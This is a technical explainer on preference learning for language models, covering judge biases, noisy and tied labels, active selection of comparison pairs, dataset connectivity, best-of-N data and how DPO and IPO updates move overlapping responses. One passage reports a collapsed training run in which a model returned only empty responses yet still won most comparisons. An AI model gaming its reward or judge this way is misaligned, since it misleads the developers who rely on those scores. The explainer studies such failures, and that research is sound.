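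Developers can randomize the order in which a judge sees the two responses. Position bias then adds random noise to the labels, because neither response is more likely to benefit. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments, but it also shows which verdicts to distrust, since some change when the order is swapped.

### When length decides

Swapping the order of two responses doesn't remove a judge's preference for the longer one, because their lengths stay the same. Suppose one judge chooses between equally good responses by tossing a fair coin, and another picks the longer one 60% of the time. Over 10,000 pairs, the coin-tossing judge picks the longer response about 5,000 times, give or take 50 or so, and the biased judge picks it about 6,000 times. Collecting more pairs brings the coin-tossing judge's labels closer to an even split, but only makes the biased judge's preference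 for length clearer.

A reward model that fits the biased labels perfectly gives the longer response an advantage of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, although the true difference is zero. Under DPO, the implicit margin would settle at the same value. With β = 0.1, that means a change of about 4.1 in the log-odds, so the model becomes about 58 times as likely to write the longer response relative to the shorter one as it was before training. This is the end point of training on these pairs alone, and a real run would stop earlier and include pairs where quality matters. Still, a modest habit in the judge can become a large one in the model. (Length is a spurious feature here, and a later section covers the theory of those.)

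Random noise does less harm on average, but it still makes preferences look weaker than they are. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyses what happens when annotators who see a tie must pick a winner and do so at random. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 20% have no preference. The labels then split 70 to 30 in favour of A, compared with 75 to 25 among annotators who have a preference. Liu and colleagues prove that these random choices shrink the measured difference in reward without reversing it.

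If a share e of labels is flipped at random, the better response's lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and detecting that lead takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels. That is roughly 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and more than six times as many at 30%.

Both people and AI judges lean towards longer responses. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs in seven languages and compared them with those of 12 AI judges. On average, the AI judges picked the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%, and ten of the 12 AI judges favoured it more often than people did. People called a tie on overall quality for 13.8% of pairs and on truthfulness for 72.4%, while the AI judges called far fewer ties. These figures aren't limited to close pairs.

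The AI judges' extra preference for longer responses also depended on how much the lengths differed. On overall quality, the judges favoured the longer response no more than people did when the lengths were within 25% of each other. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. This extra preference may therefore affect comparisons between two samples from one model less than comparisons between different models, as long as the two samples are similar in length. The study can't show that length itself caused the difference, because longer responses also had different content. Only one person annotated each pair, with a second reviewing the work, so some of the human ties may be doubtful.

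*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains why comparisons alone can't reveal how much a judge overvalues length. Suppose a judge's preference depends only on the sum θ + cx, where θ is a response's true quality, x is its length and c is the judge's bonus for length. A judge with a length bonus would then give the same verdicts as an unbiased judge would if the longer responses really were better, however many comparisons a developer collects. Measuring the bonus requires outside information, such as human labels or pairs built to differ only in length.

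The same work tested 15 judges and found a strong length bias in the cheap ones and none in the most capable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that the bias shrank but did not disappear. The bias rate for meaningless padding was 55% with the small Qwen3 model and about 13% with the MiniMax models.

A panel of AI judges helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28), and their majority vote was slightly less accurate than the best judge alone. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator gave another. In 57% of those cases, the annotator had called a tie, so a unanimous panel is weak evidence that one response is better.

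### Reward models on close pairs

Reward models score each response separately, so they have no position bias, but they too favour one response when people see a tie. Zhang and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to convert scores from the reward model Skywork into the probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. This probability averaged 0.84 when people clearly preferred one response, and 0.76 when most annotators called a tie, although it should then have been near 0.5.

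The researchers also trained their own reward model on MultiPref. Training it on every annotator's label instead of the majority's reduced its average confidence on ties from 0.66 to 0.58, but also reduced it on clear preferences, from 0.79 to 0.67.

Reward models disagree about which response in a close pair is better. Liu and colleagues show examples from Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, which other researchers had scored with ten separately trained reward models. In one, the user wants help setting up a running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program they are looking for. The score difference averaged 0.003 across the ten models, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so a typical model slightly favored one response, but which one depended on the model.

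Picking the pair with the largest margin doesn't fully solve this problem. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) took self-generated pairs chosen for their wide margin under one strong reward model and rescored them with a second. The two models did about equally well on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but many of the pairs were ambiguous by the second model's scores. This would be expected if the highest and lowest scores partly reflect a model's random errors.

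Deng and colleagues found even less agreement between external and implicit margins. On the UltraFeedback dataset, a reward model's margins correlated only weakly with the implicit margins of a model trained with DPO. The implicit margins of two models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, correlated strongly. But both models came from the same family and learned from the same kind of preference data, so their agreement may reflect shared errors.

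Some small margins result from a weak reward model. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) had GPT-4 grade how much better the chosen responses were in part of the same dialogue dataset. The grades ranged from negligible to distinct, while the margins of the paper's reward models clustered around zero. The two distributions use different units, so they aren't directly comparable, but more accurate reward models had more widely spread margins.

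### What happens when researchers flip labels

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026, *PLC-DPO*) measured the damage from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of UltraFeedback pairs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the altered data with several versions of DPO designed for noisy labels. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 80 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

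| Training method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49% | 47% | 35% | 27% |
| Dr.DPO | 51% | 46% | 43% | 34% |
| ROPO | 56% | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| PLC-DPO | 67% | 66% | 71% | 62% |

With 80 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, so the small changes up to a flip rate of 10% may be chance. The declines of rDPO and Dr.DPO at 30% are too large to be chance. PLC-DPO, the researchers' own method, held up better by reversing or neutralizing labels that the model being trained contradicted or didn't confirm. ROPO also filters out suspect pairs. The table has no row for ordinary DPO on flipped labels, so it doesn't show how much worse results would be without any protection.

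The experiment also flipped labels on clear and close pairs at the same rate, whereas real labelling errors are concentrated in close pairs. The same number of errors would probably do less direct harm if they all fell on close pairs, because a flipped label on two nearly equal essays favours one that is only slightly worse, while a flipped label on the arithmetic answers 408 and 418 teaches the model to get the sum wrong.

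In a second experiment, Cho and colleagues tested ties more directly by replacing up to 30% of the pairs with pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores. As the share of ties rose from zero to 30%, PLC-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 percentage points. This suggests that forced labels on ties hurt ordinary DPO, although the growing lead doesn't show how much DPO's own performance fell.

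Detecting human ties proved harder. PLC-DPO uses the implicit margin to assign each pair a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles a tie. On MultiPref, the average weight was 0.081 for pairs with unanimous labels and 0.100 for pairs that most annotators called ties.

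## How much information a close comparison carries

Labels on near-ties are unreliable. Some are still among the most useful a developer can buy, while others are almost worthless, depending on how much the two responses differ in ways other than overall quality.

The theory comes from active learning, in which a developer chooses which examples to have labelled instead of labelling a random sample. In a typical round, the developer trains a model on the labels collected so far, uses it to score a pool of unlabelled pairs, and sends the highest-scoring pairs to labellers. A good scoring rule needs an estimate of how much the model would learn from each label, and for simple reward models there is an exact formula.

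### What one label reveals about the reward

Suppose a response y has a list of features φ(y), such as its last-layer representation, and its reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(y). The developer knows the features and wants to learn the weights w. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller comparing responses A and B prefers A with probability p = σ(w·x), where x = φ(A) − φ(B) is the difference between their features.

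Let h be 1 if the labeller picks A and 0 if the labeller picks B. The log-probability of the label is h log p + (1 − h) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to w is (h − p)x. This derivative measures how hard the label pulls on the estimated weights. At the true weights it averages zero, and its average square is

information = p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

because p(1 − p) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The outer product x xᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is xᵢxⱼ. Information from separate labels adds up, and with enough labels the inverse of the total gives the size of the errors in the estimated weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, base their method for choosing pairs on this formula.

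The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win, and falls towards zero as one becomes certain to win. The outer product is zero when the responses have identical features. For example, suppose the two features are clarity and evidence, and labellers give both a weight of 1. The last column is the sum of the information matrix's diagonal entries, which equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of x.

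| Pair | Feature difference x | Gap in reward | p(1 − p) | Squared length of x | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.249 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Trade-off | (2, −2) | 0 | 0.25 | 8 | 2 |
| Lopsided | (4, 4) | 8 | 0.0003 | 32 | 0.011 |

The trade-off pair, which resembles the two essays on closing the town centre to cars, gives about 190 times as much information as the lopsided pair and 800 times as much as the near-identical one. A comparison is therefore most informative when the responses are different but about equally good, and it gives very little information when they are nearly identical.

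When two essays are equally good, the label is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but it helps show the developer how labellers weigh clarity against evidence. If they gave clarity a weight of 2 instead of 1, the clearer essay would win 88% of the time instead of 50%, and the developer would need about 7 labels to notice. The same change would raise the win rate in the near-identical pair only from 52.5% to 55%, which would take more than 1,500 labels to notice.

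The formula assumes that the features are fixed. If the two pencil answers have nearly the same representation, x is tiny and the label provides very little information about the weights. Training the whole network can move the representations apart, which the formula for a linear reward doesn't cover.

If every pair in a dataset is an exact tie, the labels show the ratio of the weights but not their size, because weights of (1, 1) and (10, 10) both predict an even split on every pair. The developer couldn't tell whether a response that is slightly better on both counts wins 55% of the time or 95%.

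Shen, Sun and Ton deal with this by scoring each batch of pairs as a whole. They use D-optimal design, a classical rule that picks the batch whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, which keeps the region of plausible weights small in every direction. Two labels on the trade-off pair give a determinant of zero. Replacing one with a label on a pair that differs by (2, 0) raises the determinant to 0.42, although that pair alone carries only about a fifth as much information as the trade-off pair.

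When two responses differ in only one respect, such as completeness, a larger difference reveals more about the weight on that feature, but it also widens the gap, which makes the outcome more predictable and therefore less informative. Information about the weight is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. A gap of 0.2 gives about one forty-fourth as much, so a moderate gap is better than the smallest one.

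### How a plausible rule ends up comparing identical options

Robotics researchers faced this problem before language model developers did. To learn how someone wants a robot to move, they show the person two movements and ask which is better. Their software keeps a collection of weights that could explain the answers so far and searches for the next question that would narrow that collection fastest.

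One popular rule, volume removal, picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate weights. If the candidates on average give the first option a probability q, the question's score is 1 − q² − (1 − q)², which reaches its maximum of 0.5 when q is 0.5. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that showing the same movement twice always achieves this maximum. Every candidate then predicts an even split, so either answer halves every candidate's unnormalized probability. This scores as removing half of the total, even though the candidates' relative plausibility hasn't changed.

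The paper's example of a nearly as bad question involves a robot reaching for a plate at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal halves the range by having the person choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Volume removal had worked fairly well in practice because the search for the best question tends to get stuck on more useful questions before it finds the trivial one.

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain:

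information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the weights were known

Uncertainty here is entropy in bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. A question scores well if the software can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. If the two options are identical, the software's uncertainty and the person's are both 1 bit, so the information gain is zero.

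We can compare the two rules on the pairs from the last table. Suppose a developer thinks the weights (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) are equally likely.

| Pair | Volume removal score | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0 |
| Near-identical, (0.1, 0) | 0.499 | 0.0004 |
| Trade-off, (2, −2) | 0.500 | 0.47 |
| Lopsided, (4, 4) | 0.001 | 0 |

Volume removal rejects the lopsided pair but scores the other three almost the same. Information gain selects the trade-off pair, for which the two sets of weights give opposite predictions.

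In simulations with 100 artificial users, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks they tried. They then ran a study with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people with a real robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions easier on every task, and volume removal produced several pairs they couldn't tell apart. On the simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the rules again and also found that information gain led to faster learning.

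The remedy depends on a realistic model of the labeller. If the model treats people's answers as judgements of quality when people favour whichever option comes first, the software will overestimate how much it can learn from close pairs.

### What happened on language models

A developer who always labels the pairs with the smallest estimated margin risks repeating the robotics mistake, since two identical responses have a margin of zero. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) includes a synthetic test in which this happens. Of 100 pairs, 60 had clear gaps and differed in many directions. The other 40 had tiny gaps and small differences, all in nearly the same direction. By the information formula, a label on one of these 40 carries roughly a fortieth as much information as a label on one of the others. The smallest-margin rule selected them anyway, and did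 far worse than every other method, including random selection, at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels.

Yet Zhao and Jun defend labeling near-ties, because their goal is to rank every pair correctly rather than to estimate the weights accurately. If the estimated gap of a pair is 5, give or take 3, the order is already settled and more labels on that pair are unnecessary. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the order is still open. Their simpler rule therefore picks the pair whose uncertainty exceeds its estimated gap by the most. Following it means labeling near-ties until their order is settled, then moving to other pairs.

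They prove that this can save many labels. Take d pairs that each depend on a different feature, where one pair has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A rule that only reduces the largest uncertainty spreads its labels almost evenly and needs a number proportional to d/ε², while their rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. But half of those 200 labels go to ordering two almost equally good responses. A developer may not care about that order, and the advantage is real only if ranking every pair correctly is worth the labels it takes.

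Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on fixed representations from Gemma 2 2B, using Anthropic's public dialogue dataset, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Rewards trained on comparisons chosen by their rule ranked held-out pairs more accurately than rewards trained using five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, and the smallest-margin rule started slowly but nearly caught up. Their rule also did best on average when the trained rewards were used to pick the best of eight new responses, though some of the differences could have been due to chance.

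Shen, Sun and Ton compared eight selection rules with three models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) on the helpful and harmless parts of the same dataset. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000, and labeled the pairs with existing reward models. D-optimal design produced the most accurate and stable rankings, ahead of both selecting the pairs closest to 50% and selecting those with the widest estimated margins. It also worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

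In a side result from the same paper, allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved most methods and helped the closest-to-50% rule most, which fits the formula especially well. The paper doesn't explain why this helped, but a likely reason is that when two responses to the same prompt have nearly equal rewards, they are often similar in other ways too, while two equally good responses to different prompts usually have very different features. The rule could then find near-ties without also picking near-identical pairs.

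All of these experiments trained separate reward models. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the language model itself to choose pairs for DPO. One version of the rule first selects the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, then selects the pairs with the widest implicit margins rather than near-ties. The hope is that the model will be confidently wrong about some of these pairs, so that labeling them corrects large mistakes.

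Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, tested this rule on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen3 4B, using Reddit summarization and long-form question answering. It did well on Gemma but worse than random selection on Llama 2. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model gets many wide-margin pairs wrong in the first rounds but most of them right later, so labelling them then confirms what it has already learned.

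Their own method, ActiveDPO, replaces the feature difference x with the difference between the gradients of the two responses' implicit rewards. It favours pairs for which this difference is large and unlike those of pairs already chosen, so it avoids near-identical pairs but ignores p(1 − p). In each round it chose 50 pairs out of 3,000. Models trained with ActiveDPO received higher average rewards than those trained with the other methods, although on one task the difference had almost disappeared by the last round. The same kind of reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, which may inflate the scores of every method in the comparison.

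*Random Is Hard to Beat* found no such benefit. It compared the entropy-and-widest-margin rule with random selection in online DPO, using the same number of labels for each. The table shows win rates against the model before DPO on prompts that test harmlessness, averaged over three runs. Either the reward model Skywork or GPT-5-mini served as both labeller and judge.

| Model | Skywork: random | Skywork: active | GPT-5-mini: random | GPT-5-mini: active |
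|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1% | 72.7% | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9% | 61.5% | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | 68.5% | 65.1% |

With GPT-5 as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general instructions, random selection again did better than active selection, 54.7% to 49.0%. Active selection also took about 181 seconds per round, compared with about 9 for random selection.

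According to the paper, the current model's own responses are already varied and relevant, so the model learns nearly as much from a random sample of them as from a chosen one, and strongly pretrained models need only a little steering. Active selection did help in one fragile case, when Gemma 2B trained on labels from a safety reward model. Random selection lowered its average benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points, with huge differences between runs, while active selection left it unchanged. In one collapsed run of this kind, the model returned only empty responses and still won more than 70% of comparisons.

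This experiment leaves open whether near-ties are better than random pairs, because its rule was designed to pick the widest margins. The experiment also covered only models with up to 7 billion parameters.

The result was different in mathematics. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) started from a model that solved 23.5% of the grade-school problems in the benchmark GSM8K. After four rounds, the model solved 34.6% with random selection, 36.6% with entropy alone and 39.4% with entropy and wide margins combined. The paper's own method reached 43.6%, but it also trained on pairs that the model itself had labelled, so not all of its lead comes from choosing better pairs. Looking for wide margins may have helped in mathematics, and not on prompts about harmlessness, because a confident mistake in mathematics is wrong by a clear standard and a label can correct it.

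### Why a dataset needs comparisons across the quality range

A game between a chess champion and a beginner provides little information about either player, as Shen, Sun and Ton point out. Such games also provide no way to rank the players in between. If responses A, B, C and D run from best to worst and the dataset compares only A with D, it contains no evidence about B and C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure how well a dataset avoids this problem and call the measure connectivity. Take two reward functions that disagree about the responses a developer will later need to rank. Connectivity asks how much they must also disagree on the training pairs:

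connectivity = smallest value of (disagreement on training pairs ÷ disagreement on test responses)

Disagreement between two reward functions is the average squared difference in their margins on the training pairs, and the variance of the difference in their rewards on the test responses. The minimum is over all choices of two reward functions that the model could represent. If the minimum is zero, two functions can fit the training data equally well and still rank the test responses differently. When each of the four responses has its own score and every dataset has the same number of labels, the values are as follows.

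| Comparisons in the dataset | Connectivity, relative to the first row |
|---|---|
| All six pairs equally often | 1 |
| A against each of the others | 0.50 |
| Only neighbours: A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.29 |
| Only A against D | 0 |

Comparing only neighbours links all four responses, but errors accumulate along the chain from A to D. So close pairs are worth including, but a dataset made only of them is also weak. Pukdee and colleagues found something similar in a synthetic experiment with 16 items. When they varied the rejected responses from very poor to nearly as good as the chosen ones, both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

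The other quantity in their theory is the true gap in reward. An estimated margin gives the right order whenever its error is smaller than the true gap, so for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ share of test pairs with a gap of at least k − C / (k² × connectivity)

where C shrinks as the dataset grows. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that ties carry the most information. A label on a tie can teach a great deal about the weights, but test pairs with small gaps need very accurate weights before a reward model can rank them.

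The bound implies that training can fail in two ways. When margin limits learning, most gaps are so small that ordinary errors reverse the order of the responses, and better-connected comparisons can't make up for it. When connectivity limits learning, the gaps are wide enough but the dataset contains the wrong comparisons. Pukdee and colleagues produced both situations by multiplying the rewards in their synthetic task by a constant. Choosing rejected responses to increase connectivity improved accuracy when the rewards were large and had no effect when they were small.

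They also trained linear rewards on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback.

| Training dataset | Average learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but came second, so margins alone can't explain the ranking. Four datasets are weak evidence, though, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test.

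According to the same paper, the Bradley–Terry model fits when the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt. Developers who make a pair by editing a bad response into a good one break this independence, and the resulting preferences may not correspond to any single reward score.

### What best-of-N data makes learnable

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows what a reward model learns from pairs that match the best of N responses with either a random one or the worst. The analysis assumes that the labeller always identifies the best response.

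Let u be the fraction of the model's responses that are worse than a given one, so a response at the 90th percentile has u = 0.9. All N samples fall below u with probability u^N, so a response at u is the best of N with density N × u^(N − 1), compared with 1 for an ordinary sample. When the rejected response comes from a separate draw, the learned reward is the logarithm of how often a response appears as chosen divided by how often it appears as rejected. Leaving out constants, this gives

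best against random: r(u) = (N − 1) × log u

best against worst: r(u) = (N − 1) × log(u / (1 − u))

Both formulas keep the true ranking, but they give very different gaps:

| Percentiles compared | Against random, N = 2 | Against random, N = 16 | Against worst, N = 2 | Against worst, N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th and 90th | 0.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 33 |
| 90th and 99th | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 36 |

When the rejected response is chosen at random and N = 2, the reward model learns to prefer an excellent response to a good one only 52% of the time. Using the worst response as the rejected one makes the distinction between excellent and good responses much clearer.

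These formulas use only the rank of each response, not the size of the original quality gap. If a model's responses become nearly equal in quality, their percentiles still run from 0 to 100, and a perfect labeller would produce the same wide learned gaps as before. Real labellers make more mistakes on such responses, which would narrow the learned gaps.

In practice, both responses usually come from the same N samples. The chosen response then always ranks higher, so a flexible reward model can keep lowering its loss by widening every margin, and no finite solution is best. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model's rewards have a fixed limit, the solution approaches the separate-draw solution as N grows.

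Larger N therefore widens the gaps, but it also reduces connectivity. The best and worst of N samples both fall in the middle half of the quality range only if all N do. That happens for 25% of pairs when N is 2, 0.4% when N is 8 and about 0.002% when N is 16, so as N grows the dataset contains almost no comparisons between middling responses.

In a synthetic test, large N gave higher accuracy than small N when training pairs were few, but lower accuracy when they were many. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses to UltraFeedback prompts, larger N also helped when pairs were few, but small N caught up as pairs were added and never overtook it. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though the N = 2 pairs needed half as many generated responses in total.

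Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the main constraint. The case for a large N depends on how they count labels. Finding the best of 16 responses through a knockout tournament takes 15 comparisons (the paper counts four, the number of rounds). At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs would need about 30,700 human comparisons, far more than the 8,192 needed with N = 2. A large N saves labelling effort only if a person can spot the best response at a glance or a reward model does the scoring.

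Developers can also change which responses go into the pool. Because the learned gap depends on rank, adding responses whose quality lies between two others pushes those two further apart. On a safety dataset with N = 4, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy at distinguishing harmful answers from acceptable ones, while adding high-scoring responses reduced it. On grade-school mathematics, extra high-scoring responses also reduced accuracy. Most of the model's solutions already scored about as well as the correct answers in the test, so few of the extra ones fell between those answers and the plausible mistakes that the reward model had to reject.

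## What the training update does to two overlapping responses

In DPO, the update on a pair of responses is a weight multiplied by a direction. The weight depends on how far the model has already separated the two responses, and the direction depends on how much they overlap. If the responses overlap heavily, the update can be almost zero, or it can make the chosen response less probable.

### Every pair starts with the same weight

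For a pair with A chosen and B rejected, DPO moves the model's parameters along

β × σ(−m) × [g(A) − g(B)]

where m is the implicit margin and g(A) is short for ∇ log π(A). Since m usually starts at zero, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair at first. The quality gap appears nowhere in the formula, so the two equally good essays on the town centre start with the same weight as the pencil answers 408 and 418. The weights drift apart only as the margins do, and a pair that the model misranks by 3 has a weight of 0.95.

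*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in route planning, where a program can compute the exact reward of every solution. A pair of routes whose rewards differ by 0.01 produces the same training signal as a pair whose rewards differ by 10. In ordinary policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the update grows with the difference.

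Repeated labels would let the update distinguish a near-tie from a clear win. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse a single training step and find that the change in a response's log-probability is proportional to its true chance of winning minus the chance the model currently implies. At the start the implied chance is 50%, so the difference is 0.05 for a response that wins 55% of the time and 0.45 for one that wins 95% of the time. But most pairs have only one label, so the chosen response's observed win rate is 100% and the difference is 0.5 in both cases. Each update from a near-tie is therefore mostly noise, though over many near-ties the updates average out to something sensible.

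### The margin that one label requires

A single label also sets no limit on how far apart the two responses should end up. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that if A always beats B in the data, the Bradley–Terry formula fits perfectly only when the difference in reward is infinite. The best model under DPO therefore gives B a probability of zero. The constant β is supposed to keep the model near its reference, but it doesn't change this result. A single label always favours one response unanimously, and a handful of labels may all favour A even if people prefer it only 80% of the time.

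Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared error:

loss = (h − 1/(2τ))²

Here h = m/β is the change in the log-odds of A over B since training began, and τ is a constant that plays the role of β. The loss is lowest at a finite value of h. In a toy problem with three possible responses, DPO put all the probability on one response at every setting the researchers tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as τ increased. They did not test language models.

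The next table shows where each method would converge if trained on one pair with many labels, using β = τ = 0.1.

| Share of labels favouring A | Change in log-odds, DPO | Change in log-odds, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

With one label per pair, only the last row applies. IPO then stops at a finite margin, but that margin is the same for a near-tie as for a clear win.

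The fixed target can also be too low. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), IPO can reach zero loss while the trained model still ranks the rejected response higher, if the reference model favoured that response strongly enough. In the pencil pair, the reference model's log-odds favoured 418 by 0.5, so any τ above 1 would leave 418 more probable than 408.

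Zhang and colleagues make the target depend on the gap. They train on each pair in both orders, with a weight of 1 on the wrong order and a weight of 1 + λ × (gap ÷ average gap) on the right one. If λ is 1, the best margin on the logistic scale is about 0.01 for a gap one hundredth of the average and 2.4 for a gap ten times the average. This beat unweighted training on several routing and packing problems. A language model developer would have to use the external margin instead of the exact gap, and would inherit its errors. (Losses designed for ties come in a later section.)

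In practice DPO never reaches an infinite margin, because developers stop training after a few passes through the data and the weight on each pair shrinks as its margin grows. Most of the problems with similar responses come from the direction of the update.

### Token by token through the pencil pair

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so g(A) − g(B) is also a sum over tokens. If the model writes each digit as a separate token, the answers "17 × 24 = 408 pencils" and "17 × 24 = 418 pencils" each have three parts.

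Both responses have the same tokens in the same context up to and including the "4" of the answer, so their gradients on those tokens are identical and cancel exactly.

**The differing digit.** The context is still the same, but A continues with "0" and B with "1". Subtracting B's gradient from A's gives an update that raises the model's score for "0", lowers its score for "1" by the same amount and leaves every other token's score unchanged. If "0" had a probability of 0.3 and "1" had 0.5, the log-probability of "0" rises by 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 units, where the size of a unit depends on the learning rate and the weight.

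Both responses end with "8 pencils", but the "8" follows "40" in one and "41" in the other. Because the contexts differ only slightly, the gradients for this shared ending almost cancel.

The update left over from the shared ending can make the chosen response less likely. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues made this argument in *Smaug* (2024), and Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked it out for each token in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024). The argument depends on the model giving the shared text a higher probability after the correct token than after the wrong one. Suppose it gives "8" a probability of 0.9 after "40" and 0.7 after "41", with the remaining probability on one other digit. DPO pushes the probability of "8" up after "40" and down after "41". The downward push is three times as strong, because the gradient of a token's log-probability is larger when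 the token's probability is lower. The two contexts have similar representations, so each push affects both. If they affect both equally, the log-probability of "8" falls by 0.12 units after "41" and by 0.04 units after "40", where "8" is correct.

In the pencil pair, the gain of 1.2 at the differing digit outweighs the losses on two later tokens, so 408 becomes more probable. About 30 later tokens with the same loss would cancel the gain. A wrong digit near the start of a long and otherwise identical solution is therefore riskier to train on than one at the end. The effect is smaller than calculated if the two contexts share less than the calculation assumes.

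Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction on GPT-2 small, an early open language model, by training it to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen and rejected responses differed only in the word "positive" or "negative". When that word was the whole response, the chosen response became more probable. When the same words followed it in both responses, the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer.

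### When the two probabilities move together

Yuan and colleagues call the general effect gradient entanglement. For a small step, the changes are

change in log π(A) ≈ C × [|g(A)|² − g(A)·g(B)]

change in log π(B) ≈ C × [g(A)·g(B) − |g(B)|²]

where C is the learning rate times β × σ(−m), |g(A)| is the length of g(A), and g(A)·g(B) is the inner product, which is large when the gradients are long and point the same way. The gap between the two log-probabilities never shrinks, because the difference between the two lines is C times the squared length of g(A) − g(B). The individual probabilities can go either way:

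| Squared length of g(A) | Squared length of g(B) | Inner product | Change in A (chosen) | Change in B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

The first row is what a developer wants. In the second row, the chosen response loses probability even though the loss improves. This requires the inner product to exceed the squared length of g(A), which can happen only if g(B) is longer than g(A), so gradients that point the same way aren't enough. Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected response's gradient is often the longer one, and on a dataset of Reddit summaries, DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses.

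In the third row, the chosen gradient is longer and both responses become more probable. This may have happened to the larger Cantonese model trained by Cheng and colleagues, whose rejected responses became more probable. Its chosen responses were about twice as long as the rejected ones, and the gradient of a longer response sums more token gradients.

### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so if both responses in a pair lose probability, others must gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In a benign case, "408" could lose probability to "The answer is 408".

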